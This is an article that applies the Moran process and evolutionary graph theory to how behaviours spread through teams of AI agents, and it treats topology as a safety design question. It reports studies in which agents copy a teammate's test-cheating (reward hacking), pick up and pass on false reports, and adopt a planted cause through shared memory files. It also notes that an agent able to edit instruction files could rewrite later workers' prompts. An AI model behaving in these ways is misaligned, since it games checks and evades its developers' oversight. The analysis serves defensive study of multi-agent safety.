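# Interaction topology and the spread of behaviours among AI agents

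## Agent networks and the Moran process

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop, reading text, using a tool to take an action such as editing a file or sending a message, and then reading the result. Developers often run several agents on one project, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. The interaction topology of such a group is a graph whose nodes are the agents and whose links show which agents can influence which others. Evolutionary graph theory, a branch of mathematical biology, studies how the pattern of links in a population affects the chance that a new type of individual takes over. For AI safety, its results raise the question of whether developers can arrange the links between agents to slow or stop the spread of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the agents' developers and users did not intend.

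### A system of ten agents

Ten agents might work together on a piece of software. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the project into tasks, delegates them to nine workers and collects the results. The workers don't message one another, but all ten agents can read and write a shared memory file, where they note which commands work, which tests fail and what the team has decided. Systems with these parts exist. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 account in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a lead agent that delegates subtasks to other agents and saves its plan to a memory because the system cuts off any text beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments).

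The delegation graph of the ten-agent system has a directed link from each agent to every agent it gives tasks to. All nine links start at the orchestrator, one to each worker, so the graph is a star. A node's degree is the number of links it has. The orchestrator has degree 9 and each worker has degree 1, so the orchestrator is a hub, a node with far more links than most.

The communication graph has a link wherever text can pass between agents. Messages alone produce the same star, because tasks go out and reports come back between the same nine pairs. But a worker that writes a line in the file can influence all nine other agents, including the eight workers it cannot message. The graph can either include the file as an eleventh node linked to every agent, or leave it out and link every pair of agents directly, which gives the complete graph.

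| Graph of the ten-agent system | Links | Degree of the orchestrator | Degree of a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation graph | 9 (directed) | 9 | 1 |
| Communication graph, messages only | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Communication graph, file as a node of degree 10 | 19 | 10 | 2 |
| Communication graph, file replaced by direct links | 45 | 9 | 9 |

It is useful to draw the file as a node even though it isn't an agent, because a line stays in the file after the agent that wrote it has stopped, and agents that start later will read it. A designer who looked only at the delegation graph would see nine workers in separate compartments and miss the file, which is the only object that connects them all.

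The delegation and communication graphs also differ in commercial products. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes a lead session that creates tasks and teammates that work on them. Only the lead can start new teammates, but any teammate can message any other by name, so the delegation graph is close to a star while the communication graph is complete. The tool also offers a more closed arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, in which a worker does its task in its own context and returns only a summary to the agent that called it.

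### What can spread, and by what route

Behaviours can spread between agents in these systems only through text that one agent writes and another reads. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, each agent has its own conversation with the model and communicates with the others only through a messaging tool or files in a shared directory.

A false claim is the simplest thing for agents to pass on. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listener agent received reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The listener was not told that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, the accuracy of the listener's routing decisions fell to 0.62 for the company's Sonnet models, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The experiment measured only the effect on one listener, but in the ten-agent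 system, a misled worker could pass the error to everyone by noting its conclusion in the memory file.

An instruction can spread with even less cooperation from the agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks in which a shared memory stored incoming text word for word, so the system copied it automatically and no agent had to adopt it. The experiments in the paper concern goals and beliefs that agents do adopt. One of six coding agents was given a cause to promote, such as a love of whales, and at first could reach the others only by direct message. Some of the others took up the cause and recorded it in their own memory files.

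Habits can also spread without any agent arguing for them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. The agents shared a record file that listed each teammate's last submission and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

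Behaviours can also spread less visibly, through copied prompts. When a lead agent in Claude Code starts a teammate, the teammate loads the project's standing instruction file and a prompt written by the lead, so a change to either can reach agents that have never exchanged a message with whoever made it. Reusable workers are also defined in plain files, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code detects an edit to such a file within seconds and applies it at the next delegation. An agent with permission to edit one of these files could therefore alter the instructions of every later worker of that type.

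### The Moran process

The standard model of takeover in evolutionary graph theory is the Moran process, which predates the field. Patrick Moran proposed it in 1958 for an unstructured population of fixed size, and Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak placed it on a graph in 2005. In biological terms, the resident is the established type and the mutant is the new type; for agents, these stand for the usual behaviour and a new behaviour. *Amplifiers and Suppressors of Selection for the Moran Process on Undirected Graphs* (Giakkoupis, 2018) describes the process as follows.

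1. Every node holds one individual. All are residents except a single mutant, at a node drawn at random.
2. Draw one node to reproduce. A resident has weight 1 in this draw and a mutant has weight r.
3. Draw one neighbour of that node, with equal chances for all its neighbours.
4. Copy the first node's type onto the neighbour, replacing what was there, and go back to step 2.

The relative fitness r is the ratio of a mutant's chance of being copied to a resident's. The mutation is advantageous if r is above 1, neutral if r equals 1, and disadvantageous if r is below 1. With ten agents, one of them a mutant, and r = 1.1, the mutant has a 1.1/10.1, or 10.9%, chance of being copied in any one draw, and each resident has a 9.9% chance.

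On a connected graph, the process is certain to end in either fixation, where every node carries the mutant type, or extinction, where none does. The process cannot leave either state, because no new mutants arise. The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's type ends up on every node.

### The chance of takeover on the complete graph

If all ten agents read the shared file equally often, the complete graph is a reasonable first picture of the system, and it is also the case with a simple exact answer. Suppose i of N nodes are mutants. The count goes up when a mutant reproduces onto a resident and down when a resident reproduces onto a mutant. *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* gives the two probabilities:

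up(i) = [ir / (ir + N − i)] × [(N − i) / (N − 1)]

down(i) = [(N − i) / (ir + N − i)] × [i / (N − 1)]

The probability that the number of mutants falls, divided by the probability that it rises, is 1/r. The number of mutants, i, cancels out, so a rise is r times as likely as a fall whether mutants are rare or common.

Now write F(i) for the chance of fixation from i mutants, with F(0) = 0 and F(N) = 1. The value of F(i) has to equal the average of F over what may happen in the next step, which means that

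up(i) × [F(i+1) − F(i)] = down(i) × [F(i) − F(i−1)].

Each increment of F is therefore 1/r times the one before it. The first increment is F(1) itself, the next is F(1)/r, then F(1)/r², and so on up to F(1)/r^(N−1). Together the N increments must add up to 1. Summing the geometric series gives the fixation probability of a single mutant:

**F(1) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)**

When r = 1 all the increments are equal and the answer is 1/N. The table gives some values.

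| Relative fitness r | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.000003 |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 1.1 | 0.148 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A mutant behaviour with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1) usually dies out in a team of ten, although the advantage raises its chance of takeover from 10% to about 15%. The main risk is at the start, when only one node has the behaviour and the next change is a loss with probability 1/(1 + r), or 48%. In a team of a hundred, the same advantage raises the chance from 1% to 9%, close to the limit of 1 − 1/r for very large populations. Luck matters more in small groups, so a behaviour that agents copy 10% less often than the usual one still takes over about one in seventeen teams of ten, but almost never a team of a hundred.

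Several agents can start a new behaviour at once, because copies of one model tend to act alike. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. For i starting mutants, Giakkoupis gives the chance of taking over the whole population as (1 − 1/r^i)/(1 − 1/r^N). In the team of ten with r = 1.1, this chance is 0.148 with one starter, 0.282 with two and 0.617 with five.

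The details of the copying rule matter little on this graph. In Moran's original version, a copy can replace its own parent. *The Moran process on a random graph* (2024) represents this as a complete graph where each node also links to itself. These self-links add steps in which nothing changes, but they don't affect the chance of takeover. Under death-Birth updating, where a node loses its occupant and then copies a neighbour, the formula in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives the team of ten a takeover chance of 0.142 instead of 0.148.

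### Chance, time and reach

Changing the links between agents could change the chance of takeover. A graph is an amplifier of selection if it gives advantageous mutants a higher fixation probability than the complete graph does, and a suppressor of selection if it gives them a lower one. A designer might care about more than the chance of takeover.

The model counts time in steps. *Fixation times on directed graphs* defines the fixation time as the average over only those runs that end in fixation, and the absorption time as the average over all runs. In a team of ten on the complete graph with r = 1.1, a successful takeover needs about 80 steps on average, or eight acts of copying per agent. Even a very large advantage does not make takeover immediate, because towards the end most copies land on agents that already have the behaviour. As r grows without limit, the time on the complete graph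 approaches (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), which is about 25 steps for ten agents, according to *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (2026). For large populations and a fixed advantage, the time grows in proportion to N log N, according to *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* (2018). *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (2018) found that fixation times have a skewed distribution, so some takeovers last much longer than these averages.

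Hindersin and Traulsen (2014), in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*, found no obvious relation between how likely a takeover is and how long it takes. An amplifier can slow the takeovers it makes more likely, and removing links from some small graphs speeds takeover up. A slow takeover gives people who monitor agents time to step in, so a designer might accept a somewhat higher chance of takeover in exchange for more time.

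Reach is the number of agents the behaviour gets to when takeover fails. The formula above also covers reach. The odds that the number of mutants goes up or down do not depend on N, so the chance that it reaches k before the mutants die out is (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^k). In the team of ten with r = 1.1, the new behaviour holds five agents at once in 24% of runs and takes over in 15%. In the 9% of runs that make up the difference, it converts half the team and then vanishes. Counting only takeovers would class those runs as successes for the defence, although five agents cheating on tests or repeating a false claim can do plenty of damage before the behaviour dies out.

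In some systems, reach is the only measure that applies. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted honest agents never did, so cheating could neither go extinct nor become fixed. With the honest agents silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

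### The translation as a hypothesis

To apply the Moran process to AI agents, we can treat each agent as an individual and its behaviour as its type. Reproduction then happens when an agent reads another's output and adopts that agent's behaviour in place of its own. Relative fitness is the rate at which agents copy the new behaviour divided by the rate at which they copy the usual one. This mapping is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it, including that agents can invent the same behaviour without copying. Giakkoupis notes that the Moran process can model how ideas spread in a social network, but stresses that results for it do not in general extend to similar diffusion processes. Even within biology, *Exploring and mapping the universe of evolutionary graphs* questions whether the theory transfers directly to river systems or to the cell populations of the colon, two of its more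 natural applications.

The hypothesis makes predictions that an experiment could refute. One could estimate r by showing single agents a colleague's work and counting how often they adopt the new behaviour and how often the usual one. If r were 1.1, the new behaviour should take over a fully connected team of ten in about 15% of runs. Distinguishing that from the 10% expected if neither behaviour had an advantage would take roughly 340 runs, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A stronger test would change only the links between agents and keep the agents, tasks and planted behaviour the same. If the takeover rate then failed to move in the direction the theory predicts for the new graph, the Moran process would be the wrong model for that system.

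## Proved results on the chance and time of takeover

### Regular graphs and the isothermal theorem

The theory predicts that many changes to the links between agents do not affect the chance of takeover. If the developers of the ten-agent system removed the shared file and let each agent exchange messages with only two others, in a ring, the communication graph would shrink from 45 links to 10. Under the Moran process, a new behaviour with r = 1.1 would take over 14.8% of such teams, the same share as on the complete graph.

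In *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak explained this with the isothermal theorem: a graph whose nodes all have the same temperature has the same fixation probability as the complete graph. A node's temperature is the sum of the weights of its incoming links, where a link's weight is the chance that a copy from the first node lands on the second. The higher a node's temperature, the more often its neighbours overwrite it. If every node chooses evenly among its neighbours, a neighbour with d links adds 1/d to the temperature. In a regular graph, every node has d neighbours with d links each, so every node has temperature 1 and the theorem applies.

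The proof compares the weight that leaves the mutants with the weight that enters them. Suppose m nodes are mutants. The outgoing weights of any node add up to 1, because a node that reproduces sends out exactly one copy. If all temperatures are equal, the incoming weights of any node also add up to 1. The mutants therefore have a total outgoing weight of m and a total incoming weight of m. Part of this weight, c, runs from mutant to mutant and counts once in each total. That leaves m − c on the links from mutants to residents and the same amount on the links from residents to mutants. If F is the summed fitness of all nodes, then

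chance that the number of mutants rises = r(m − c)/F

chance that the number of mutants falls = (m − c)/F

The number of mutants is r times as likely to rise as to fall, wherever the mutants are. The same ratio produced the formula for the complete graph, so the rest of that calculation applies here too. The shape of the graph matters only through m − c, which determines how often the number of mutants changes. Cutting links evenly can therefore slow a takeover but not make it less likely.

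The main text of the 2005 paper presents equal temperatures as necessary, as well as sufficient, for a graph to match the complete graph's chance of takeover. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (Galanis, Göbel and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample, a graph with unequal temperatures on which a randomly placed mutant has exactly the complete graph's chance. The formal theorem in the 2005 supplement is correct, because it requires the chances to match for every number of starting mutants. A designer can infer from unequal temperatures that the chance of takeover may differ from the standard value, but not whether it would be higher or lower.

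### Why a star amplifies

Without the shared file, all messages pass through the orchestrator, so the communication graph of the ten-agent system is a star. All nine workers send every copy to the orchestrator, so it has temperature 9. Each worker receives one ninth of the orchestrator's copies and therefore has temperature 1/9.

In a large star, the orchestrator's type changes many times between two changes among the workers, so we can treat it as random. If i of n workers are mutants, the orchestrator is a mutant with probability ir/(ir + n − i), which is the mutants' share of the copies that workers send. The mutants gain a worker when a mutant orchestrator reproduces onto a resident worker, and lose one when a resident orchestrator reproduces onto a mutant worker:

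gain is proportional to [ir/(ir + n − i)] × r × (n − i)/n

loss is proportional to [(n − i)/(ir + n − i)] × i/n

On the star, a mutant's fitness r counts twice, once when workers compete to overwrite the orchestrator and once when the orchestrator reproduces. For large N, its chance of takeover is therefore about the same as that of a mutant with fitness r² on the complete graph, and approaches 1 − 1/r². At r = 1.1, this limit is 0.174, compared with 0.091 on the complete graph.

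The effect is smaller in a team of ten. Solving the equations for a star with one orchestrator and nine workers gives a takeover probability of 0.182 at r = 1.1, compared with 0.148 on the complete graph. A behaviour at a disadvantage does worse on the star, with a probability of 0.041 instead of 0.059 at r = 0.9. These figures average over all ten starting points. At r = 1.1, a behaviour that starts in a worker takes over the star with probability 0.199. The probability is only 0.024 for one that starts in the orchestrator, because a worker's next message is likely to overwrite it. The star's amplification depends on Birth-death updating and a random starting point, and the next section shows how other assumptions reverse it.

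Lieberman and colleagues simulated scale-free networks of 100 nodes, in which a few nodes hold most of the links. These networks amplified selection almost as much as a star when mutants had a slight advantage, but behaved like the complete graph when the advantage was very large.

### Graphs that make takeover almost certain

A strong amplifier is a family of graphs on which the chance of takeover approaches 1 as the number of nodes grows, for any fixed r above 1. Lieberman and colleagues proposed the superstar as one. In a superstar, a central node sends copies to several large groups of nodes, called reservoirs. Each reservoir feeds into a one-way chain of k − 2 nodes that leads back to the centre. A random mutant almost always starts in a reservoir, where the centre seldom overwrites it. They argued in 2005 that each further node on the way to the centre multiplies the odds in the mutant's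 favour by r, so a large superstar would have a takeover probability of 1 − 1/r^k. With a long enough chain, any advantageous mutant would then be almost certain to take over.

This formula was wrong, although other researchers cited it for years. In *On the fixation probability of superstars*, Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) examined the case k = 5. They asked how likely one reservoir mutant is ever to place a mutant in the centre that then reproduces, which must happen for takeover to occur. They wrote a linear equation for each of the 31 ways to place mutants on the five relevant nodes, solved the system by computer algebra, and found that for large graphs the fixation probability is at most 1 − (r + 1)/(2r⁵ + r + 1). At r = 2 this upper limit is 0.955, while the original formula gives 0.969. The formula exceeds the limit for every r of 1.42 or more.

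At smaller advantages, the evidence against the formula comes from simulation. With r = 1.1 and about 40,000 nodes, Díaz and colleagues found a takeover rate of 0.248 for k = 3, close to the predicted 0.249. For k = 12 they found 0.419, well below the predicted 0.681. They acknowledged that their graphs may have been too small to show the limiting value.

Jamieson-Lane and Hauert (2013), in *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised*, traced the mistake to the original argument's assumption that neighbouring nodes in the chain are independent. Mutants travel along the chain in unbroken runs, so a mutant's copy usually replaces another mutant and leaves the number of mutants unchanged. With this correction, the chance of extinction for a chain of H nodes is close to 1/(r⁴H) when H is large. It therefore falls in inverse proportion to the chain's length, not exponentially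 as in the original formula. The chance of takeover on superstars should still approach 1 as the chain grows, but far more slowly than researchers had believed.

The correction was itself a heuristic argument. Galanis and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof that strong amplifiers exist, using a family of graphs they devised called megastars. A megastar replaces each chain with a single feeder node followed by a clique, a group in which every node links to every other. A clique is better than a chain at turning one mutant into many. On a megastar of n nodes, the probability of extinction is at most (log n)^23/√n. This bound approaches zero as n grows, but it drops below 1 only for graphs with more than 10^110 nodes, so the theorem settles a question about limits and has no direct bearing on any network that anyone could build.

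Strong amplifiers do not need directed links. Goldberg, Lapinskas and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotically Optimal Amplifiers for the Moran Process*, constructed undirected ones, which they named incubators, and Giakkoupis independently found a similar family. An incubator consists of many stars whose centres all link to one large central group. The first mutant usually appears on the outer node of a star, where it is unlikely to be overwritten, and repeatedly sends copies through the star's centre into the central group. Once a copy establishes itself there, the group can overwrite the centres of all the stars. For dense incubators, Goldberg and colleagues proved that the mutant's chance of extinction is at most 71/(r(r − 1)²n)^(1/3). At r = 1.1, this bound guarantees a higher chance of takeover than the complete graph only above about 43 million nodes.

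They also proved that on any strongly connected graph, meaning one where every node can reach every other along the links, a single random mutant dies out with a probability above 1/(5r√n). No arrangement of links can therefore make its takeover certain in a finite population.

In all these constructions, a node chooses evenly among its neighbours. Pavlogiannis, Tkadlec and colleagues (2018), in *Strong Amplifiers of Natural Selection*, dropped this assumption and allowed nodes to link to themselves. They proved that suitable weights turn almost any family of undirected graphs with self-links into a strong amplifier. The only condition, which the complete graph easily meets, is that the longest distance between two nodes grows more slowly than n^(1−ε), for some fixed ε above 0.

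Among agents, weights represent how often one agent's output reaches each of the others. A diagram of who can message whom is therefore not enough to classify a system. Ten agents with access to the same file could form a nearly isothermal graph or a strongly unequal one, depending on who reads whose entries. Pavlogiannis and colleagues also proved that a family of graphs cannot be a strong amplifier if its nodes choose evenly among their neighbours and no node has more than a fixed number of links. A developer who capped the number of contacts per agent and kept the traffic even would rule out near-certain takeover, though not milder amplification.

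### Roots and other suppressors

A root is a node with no incoming links. If a graph has exactly one root, from which every other node can be reached, the mutant takes over if and only if it starts at the root. Nothing can overwrite the root, so its type never disappears and eventually fills the graph. If the mutant starts at a random node, its chance of takeover is therefore 1/N for any r. Lieberman and colleagues proved that only graphs with one root have this property. They compare such a graph to a company so hierarchical that only the chief executive's ideas prevail.

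If the orchestrator instructed the nine workers but read nothing they produced, the ten-agent system would have one root. A behaviour with r = 2 would then have a 10% chance of taking over, compared with 50% on the complete graph. If the workers also reported back to the orchestrator, the graph would become the two-way star, which is an amplifier. The section on designing communication and delegation graphs covers whether one-way delegation is practical.

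The protection has two drawbacks. A behaviour that starts at the root always takes over, even if agents copy it less readily than the usual one. A single root also raises the chance of takeover for behaviours that agents copy less readily. At r = 0.9, that chance rises from 0.059 on the complete graph to 0.100 with a single root in a team of ten, and from three in a million to one in a hundred in a team of a hundred. To judge whether a single root would help, a developer would have to know whether agents copy the behaviours of concern more readily than normal work.

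With two or more roots, no single mutant can take over the whole graph, because each root keeps its own type for ever. For the same reason, a mutant that starts at a root cannot die out, and it keeps sending copies to every node downstream. A mutant can therefore persist and spread through part of the graph even though its fixation probability is zero. In a team with two independent orchestrators, for example, one could cheat indefinitely, along with a changing share of the workers that both instruct.

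If every agent can reach every other, the chance of takeover can be reduced by less. Giakkoupis cites a proof that the average chance on a strongly connected graph is at least 1/N when r is above 1. For ten agents and r = 1.1, the average chance therefore cannot fall below 0.100, which is about a third lower than the 0.148 on the complete graph. The possible reduction grows with the number of agents and with the advantage. For a hundred agents and the same r, the limit is 0.010, compared with 0.091 on the complete graph.

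Researchers took more than a decade to find undirected graphs that come near this floor. George Mertzios and colleagues gave an early example, on which the chance of takeover in large graphs is at most half that on the complete graph, but they proved this only for r between 1 and 4/3. Giakkoupis then constructed a strong suppressor, a family of graphs on which the chance of takeover approaches zero as the graph grows, for any fixed r. Each graph has a large group of n nodes, a middle group of n^(3/4) and a small group of √n. Each node in the large group links to one node in the middle group and to every node in the small group.

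With n = 10,000, the groups have 10,000, 1,000 and 100 nodes, and a random mutant starts in the large group nine times out of ten. There it has 101 neighbours, only one of them in the middle group. That neighbour has just ten links, so it acts as a weak root and is about ten times as likely to overwrite the mutant as to be overwritten by it. Nearly all the mutant's copies go to the small group, where each node takes in about 99 copies for every one it sends out, so most of them are overwritten before they can reproduce.

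Giakkoupis proved that the chance of takeover on this family of graphs is at most of the order of r² log n/n^(1/4). The bound shrinks so slowly that, even with a constant factor of 1, it would fall below the complete graph's 9% at r = 1.1 only beyond about fifty billion nodes. The actual chance on smaller graphs may be well below the bound, but the theorem does not prove this.

Exact calculations cover graphs of the sizes that matter for agent teams. In *Suppressors of Selection*, Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2016) used a supercomputer to calculate the chance of takeover (the fixation probability) on every undirected graph of up to ten nodes, for values of r from 0.25 to 10. They found exactly one suppressor among the graphs with six nodes. They built larger graphs from it and proved, by computing the exact formulas, that the versions with six, eight and ten nodes lower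 the chance of takeover for every r above 1.

The ten-node version could describe a team of agents in which eight all communicate with one another. The other two communicate with each other, and each also communicates with four of the eight, with no overlap. The suppression is slight and fades as the graphs in the family get larger. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues needed 100 million simulated runs for each value of r to measure it on graphs of 12 and 24 nodes. It is also sensitive to small changes in the links. When they attached one of the outer nodes of the six-node graph to three inner nodes and the other to only one, the graph became an amplifier above a fairly small value of r. A real team's links would have to match the plan very closely for such a design to help.

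### How long a takeover takes

A new behaviour is as likely to take over on a ring as on the complete graph, but takeover takes longer. Mutants on a ring form one unbroken block, which can grow or shrink only at its two ends. When five of ten agents have the new behaviour, the links from mutants to residents have a total weight of 1 on the ring and 2.8 on the complete graph, so changes are correspondingly rarer on the ring. At r = 1.1, a successful takeover takes an average of 163 steps on a ring of ten agents, compared with 80 on the complete graph. For large N, the time grows in proportion to N² on the ring and N log N on the complete graph.

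Takeover is slower still on the star, where a team of ten takes an average of 651 steps at r = 1.1. Even a behaviour with an overwhelming advantage needs about 174 steps, compared with 25 on the complete graph, because a worker changes only when the process draws the orchestrator and the orchestrator then picks that worker. Chance setbacks therefore explain only part of the delay. *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* proves that the time on a large star grows in proportion to N² log N.

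Cold nodes cause both the star's amplification and its slowness. They protect the first mutant while it is rare, and they protect the last residents just as well at the end of a takeover. Brewster, Lippner and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation location in structured populations*, studied where the last resident survives and derived an exact expression for how long the process spends with only one resident left. On a star, the last resident is always an outer node. For the team of ten at r = 1.1, their expression gives about 85 steps for this final phase on the star. That is longer than an entire takeover on the complete graph, where the final phase lasts about 9 steps.

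The result could also help with monitoring when an observer can inspect only one node to check whether a takeover is complete. The most informative node is usually the one where the last resident is most likely to survive, and Brewster and colleagues found that this tends to be a cold node. In the star-shaped team it is a worker, since the orchestrator may have changed type many times before the last worker does.

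The same conflict is extreme in strong amplifiers. In *Fast and strong amplifiers of natural selection*, Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2021) proved that every strong amplifier is slower than the complete graph once the population is large enough. The minimum slowdown in their theorem is inversely proportional to the chance of extinction, and many older constructions are far slower than this minimum. Giakkoupis cites proofs that the average duration of all runs is at most of order N⁴ steps on an undirected graph with r above 1, but can grow exponentially with N on some directed graphs.

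Tkadlec and colleagues also showed that a large delay is avoidable. Their selection reactor has a well-mixed hub and isolated outer nodes, and copies rarely cross between them. If the hub's size and the crossing rate are chosen suitably, the chance of takeover approaches 1 and the time exceeds N log N only by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. In their version, this factor is the fifth power of a slowly growing number. It is already 243 when that number is 3, so "only marginally slower" describes very large populations but not necessarily small ones.

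The table lists these results. The rows for ten agents give exact solutions of the model's equations. In the rows for large N, the times show only how the number of steps grows with N, without constant factors.

| Graph | Chance of takeover at r = 1.1 | Steps to takeover | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, ten agents | 0.148 | 80 | computed |
| Ring, ten agents | 0.148 | 163 | computed |
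| Star, ten agents | 0.182 | 651 | computed |
| One-way star with a single root, ten agents | 0.100 | 247 | computed |
| Complete graph, large N | 0.091 | N log N | proved |
| Ring, large N | 0.091 | N² | proved |
| Star, large N | 0.174 | N² log N | proved |
| Balanced bipartite graph, large N | 0.174 | N^(1+α) log N, for any chosen α above 0 | proved |
| Superstar with k = 5, about 40,000 nodes | 0.333 | not measured | simulated |
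| Superstar with k = 12, about 42,000 nodes | 0.419 | not measured | simulated |
| Megastar, large N | approaches 1 | more than N log N | proved |
| Selection reactor, large N | approaches 1 | slightly more than N log N | proved |
| Undirected strong suppressor, large N | approaches 0 | at most N⁴, averaged over all runs | proved |
| Any graph with one root | 1/N | depends on the graph | proved |
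| Any graph with several roots | 0 | never | proved |

### The trade-off between chance and time

*Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* calculates the chance and time of takeover at r = 1.1 for all 11,117 connected undirected graphs with eight nodes. Takeover was fastest on the complete graph and most likely on the star. These two graphs are the ends of a trade-off curve. For any graph on the curve, every graph with a higher chance of takeover also takes longer. The complete graph and the star were also at the ends of the curve for nine nodes and for other values of r above 1.

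The balanced bipartite graph in the table comes from the same work. It has two large groups of very different sizes, and every node links to all the nodes in the other group. The smaller group acts as a set of parallel hubs. In the limit, the chance of takeover is the same as on the star, but most of the star's delay is gone. A company that replaced one overloaded orchestrator with several interchangeable ones, all in contact with every worker, would move its system closer to this structure. That would make the system less safe, because the amplification would remain and there would be less time to intervene.

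The search was for structures that speed up evolution, whereas a safety designer wants takeovers to be both rare and slow. Some of the eight-node graphs had a lower chance of takeover and a longer takeover time than the complete graph. The calculations also suggest that the complete graph is a poor choice for anyone who wants time to react. The reported exceptions are minor. For example, one small directed graph is a suppressor but has slightly faster takeovers than the complete graph of the same size.

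If new behaviours keep arising, the chance and time of takeover can be combined into the expected time until the first completed takeover. This is the expected wait for a mutant that will succeed, 1/(Nμρ) generations, plus the time it then needs to spread, τ/N generations. Here μ is the chance that an act of copying produces the new behaviour, ρ is the fixation probability, τ is the fixation time in steps, and a generation is N steps. For the team of ten at r = 1.1, the star and the complete graph give equal times when μ is about 1 in 450. The star is faster when μ is lower, because its higher fixation probability shortens the wait by more than its slower spread adds, and it is slower when μ is higher. The formula treats mutants one at a time, so it becomes unreliable when several spread at once.

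On the complete graph, a successful takeover takes the same average time for a behaviour with fitness r as for one with fitness 1/r. In the team of ten, a behaviour that agents copy 9% less often than the usual one rarely wins, but when it does, it also takes about 80 steps. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* proves that this symmetry holds only on complete graphs and rings. On every graph, takeovers get faster as r increases beyond some value, but that value need not be 1. A somewhat more attractive behaviour can therefore take longer to spread than a less attractive one.

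The same paper analyses a process closer to posting in a shared file. When the process draws a mutant, all of the mutant's neighbours adopt the new behaviour at once with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Residents still convert one neighbour at a time. For every graph there is a value of p that gives this process the same chance of takeover as the Moran process. For a complete graph of ten with r = 1.1, that value is about 0.16 by the paper's formula. Both processes then have a 0.148 chance of takeover, but the average duration falls from 80 steps in the Moran process to fewer than 9 in the new one. An estimate of how often takeovers happen would not distinguish the two kinds of team, although people monitoring the agents would have about a ninth as much time to step in under the new process.

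## How copying rules and starting points reverse those results

### Senders that overwrite and receivers that copy

The results so far assume Birth-death updating, in which the sender acts first and its copy overwrites a neighbour. In death-Birth updating, the receiver acts first. A random node loses its occupant and then copies a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to fitness. The capital B in both names marks the step that depends on fitness.

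Agent systems contain both kinds of copying. When an orchestrator sends a worker new instructions, the worker controls neither the timing nor the source, which resembles Birth-death updating. When a worker finishes a task, clears its context and reads another agent's notes before starting the next task, the copying is closer to death-Birth updating. The same is true of Vaid's experiment with 256 agents, in which each agent saw its neighbours' latest code before writing its own. In *Mind Viruses*, the agent with a cause to promote had to send messages to the others, so the sender acted first, as in Birth-death updating.

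The order matters because it determines whether a hub's neighbours mostly overwrite it or copy it. If senders overwrite their neighbours, the nine workers in the ten-agent star keep overwriting the orchestrator. If receivers copy their neighbours, the orchestrator changes no more often than any other agent, and the workers can copy only the orchestrator.

### The degree rule for neutral mutants

The effect is easiest to calculate for a neutral mutant (r = 1). Each node is assigned a score, chosen so that the mutants' total score stays the same on average from one step to the next. The process ends with mutants on every node or on none, so a single mutant's chance of takeover equals its starting node's share of the graph's total score. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of argument in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, considering one link at a time between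 a mutant with *a* links and a resident with *b* links.

Under death-Birth updating on a network of N nodes, a resident of degree b copies a neighbouring mutant of degree a with probability 1/(Nb), and the mutant copies the resident with probability 1/(Na). If each node's score is its degree, the mutants' expected gain in total score from this pair is b × 1/(Nb), and their expected loss is a × 1/(Na). Both equal 1/N, so they cancel, and the chance of takeover is proportional to the starting node's degree.

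Under Birth-death updating, the mutant overwrites the resident with probability 1/(Na), and the resident overwrites the mutant with probability 1/(Nb). If each node's score is 1 divided by its degree, the expected gain is (1/b) × 1/(Na) and the expected loss is (1/a) × 1/(Nb). These cancel too, so the mutant's chance of takeover is inversely proportional to the degree of its starting node.

In the ten-agent star, the degrees add up to 18, so under death-Birth updating the orchestrator's chance is 9/18, or 1/2, and each worker's is 1/18. The inverse degrees add up to 1/9 + 9, or 82/9, so under Birth-death updating the orchestrator's chance is 1/82, about 0.012, and each worker's is 9/82, about 0.110. A behaviour that starts at the orchestrator is 41 times as likely to spread to every agent under death-Birth updating as under Birth-death updating. Planting the behaviour at random nodes would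 not reveal this difference, because the average over all ten nodes is 1/10 under both rules.

Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, proved that on any undirected graph, no starting node gives a neutral mutant a better than 1/N chance of taking over under both copying rules. Developers who can closely guard only one agent in a star should guard the orchestrator if workers mostly read from it. If workers mostly write to it, each worker is more likely than the orchestrator to start a takeover, and guarding one worker leaves the other eight unguarded.

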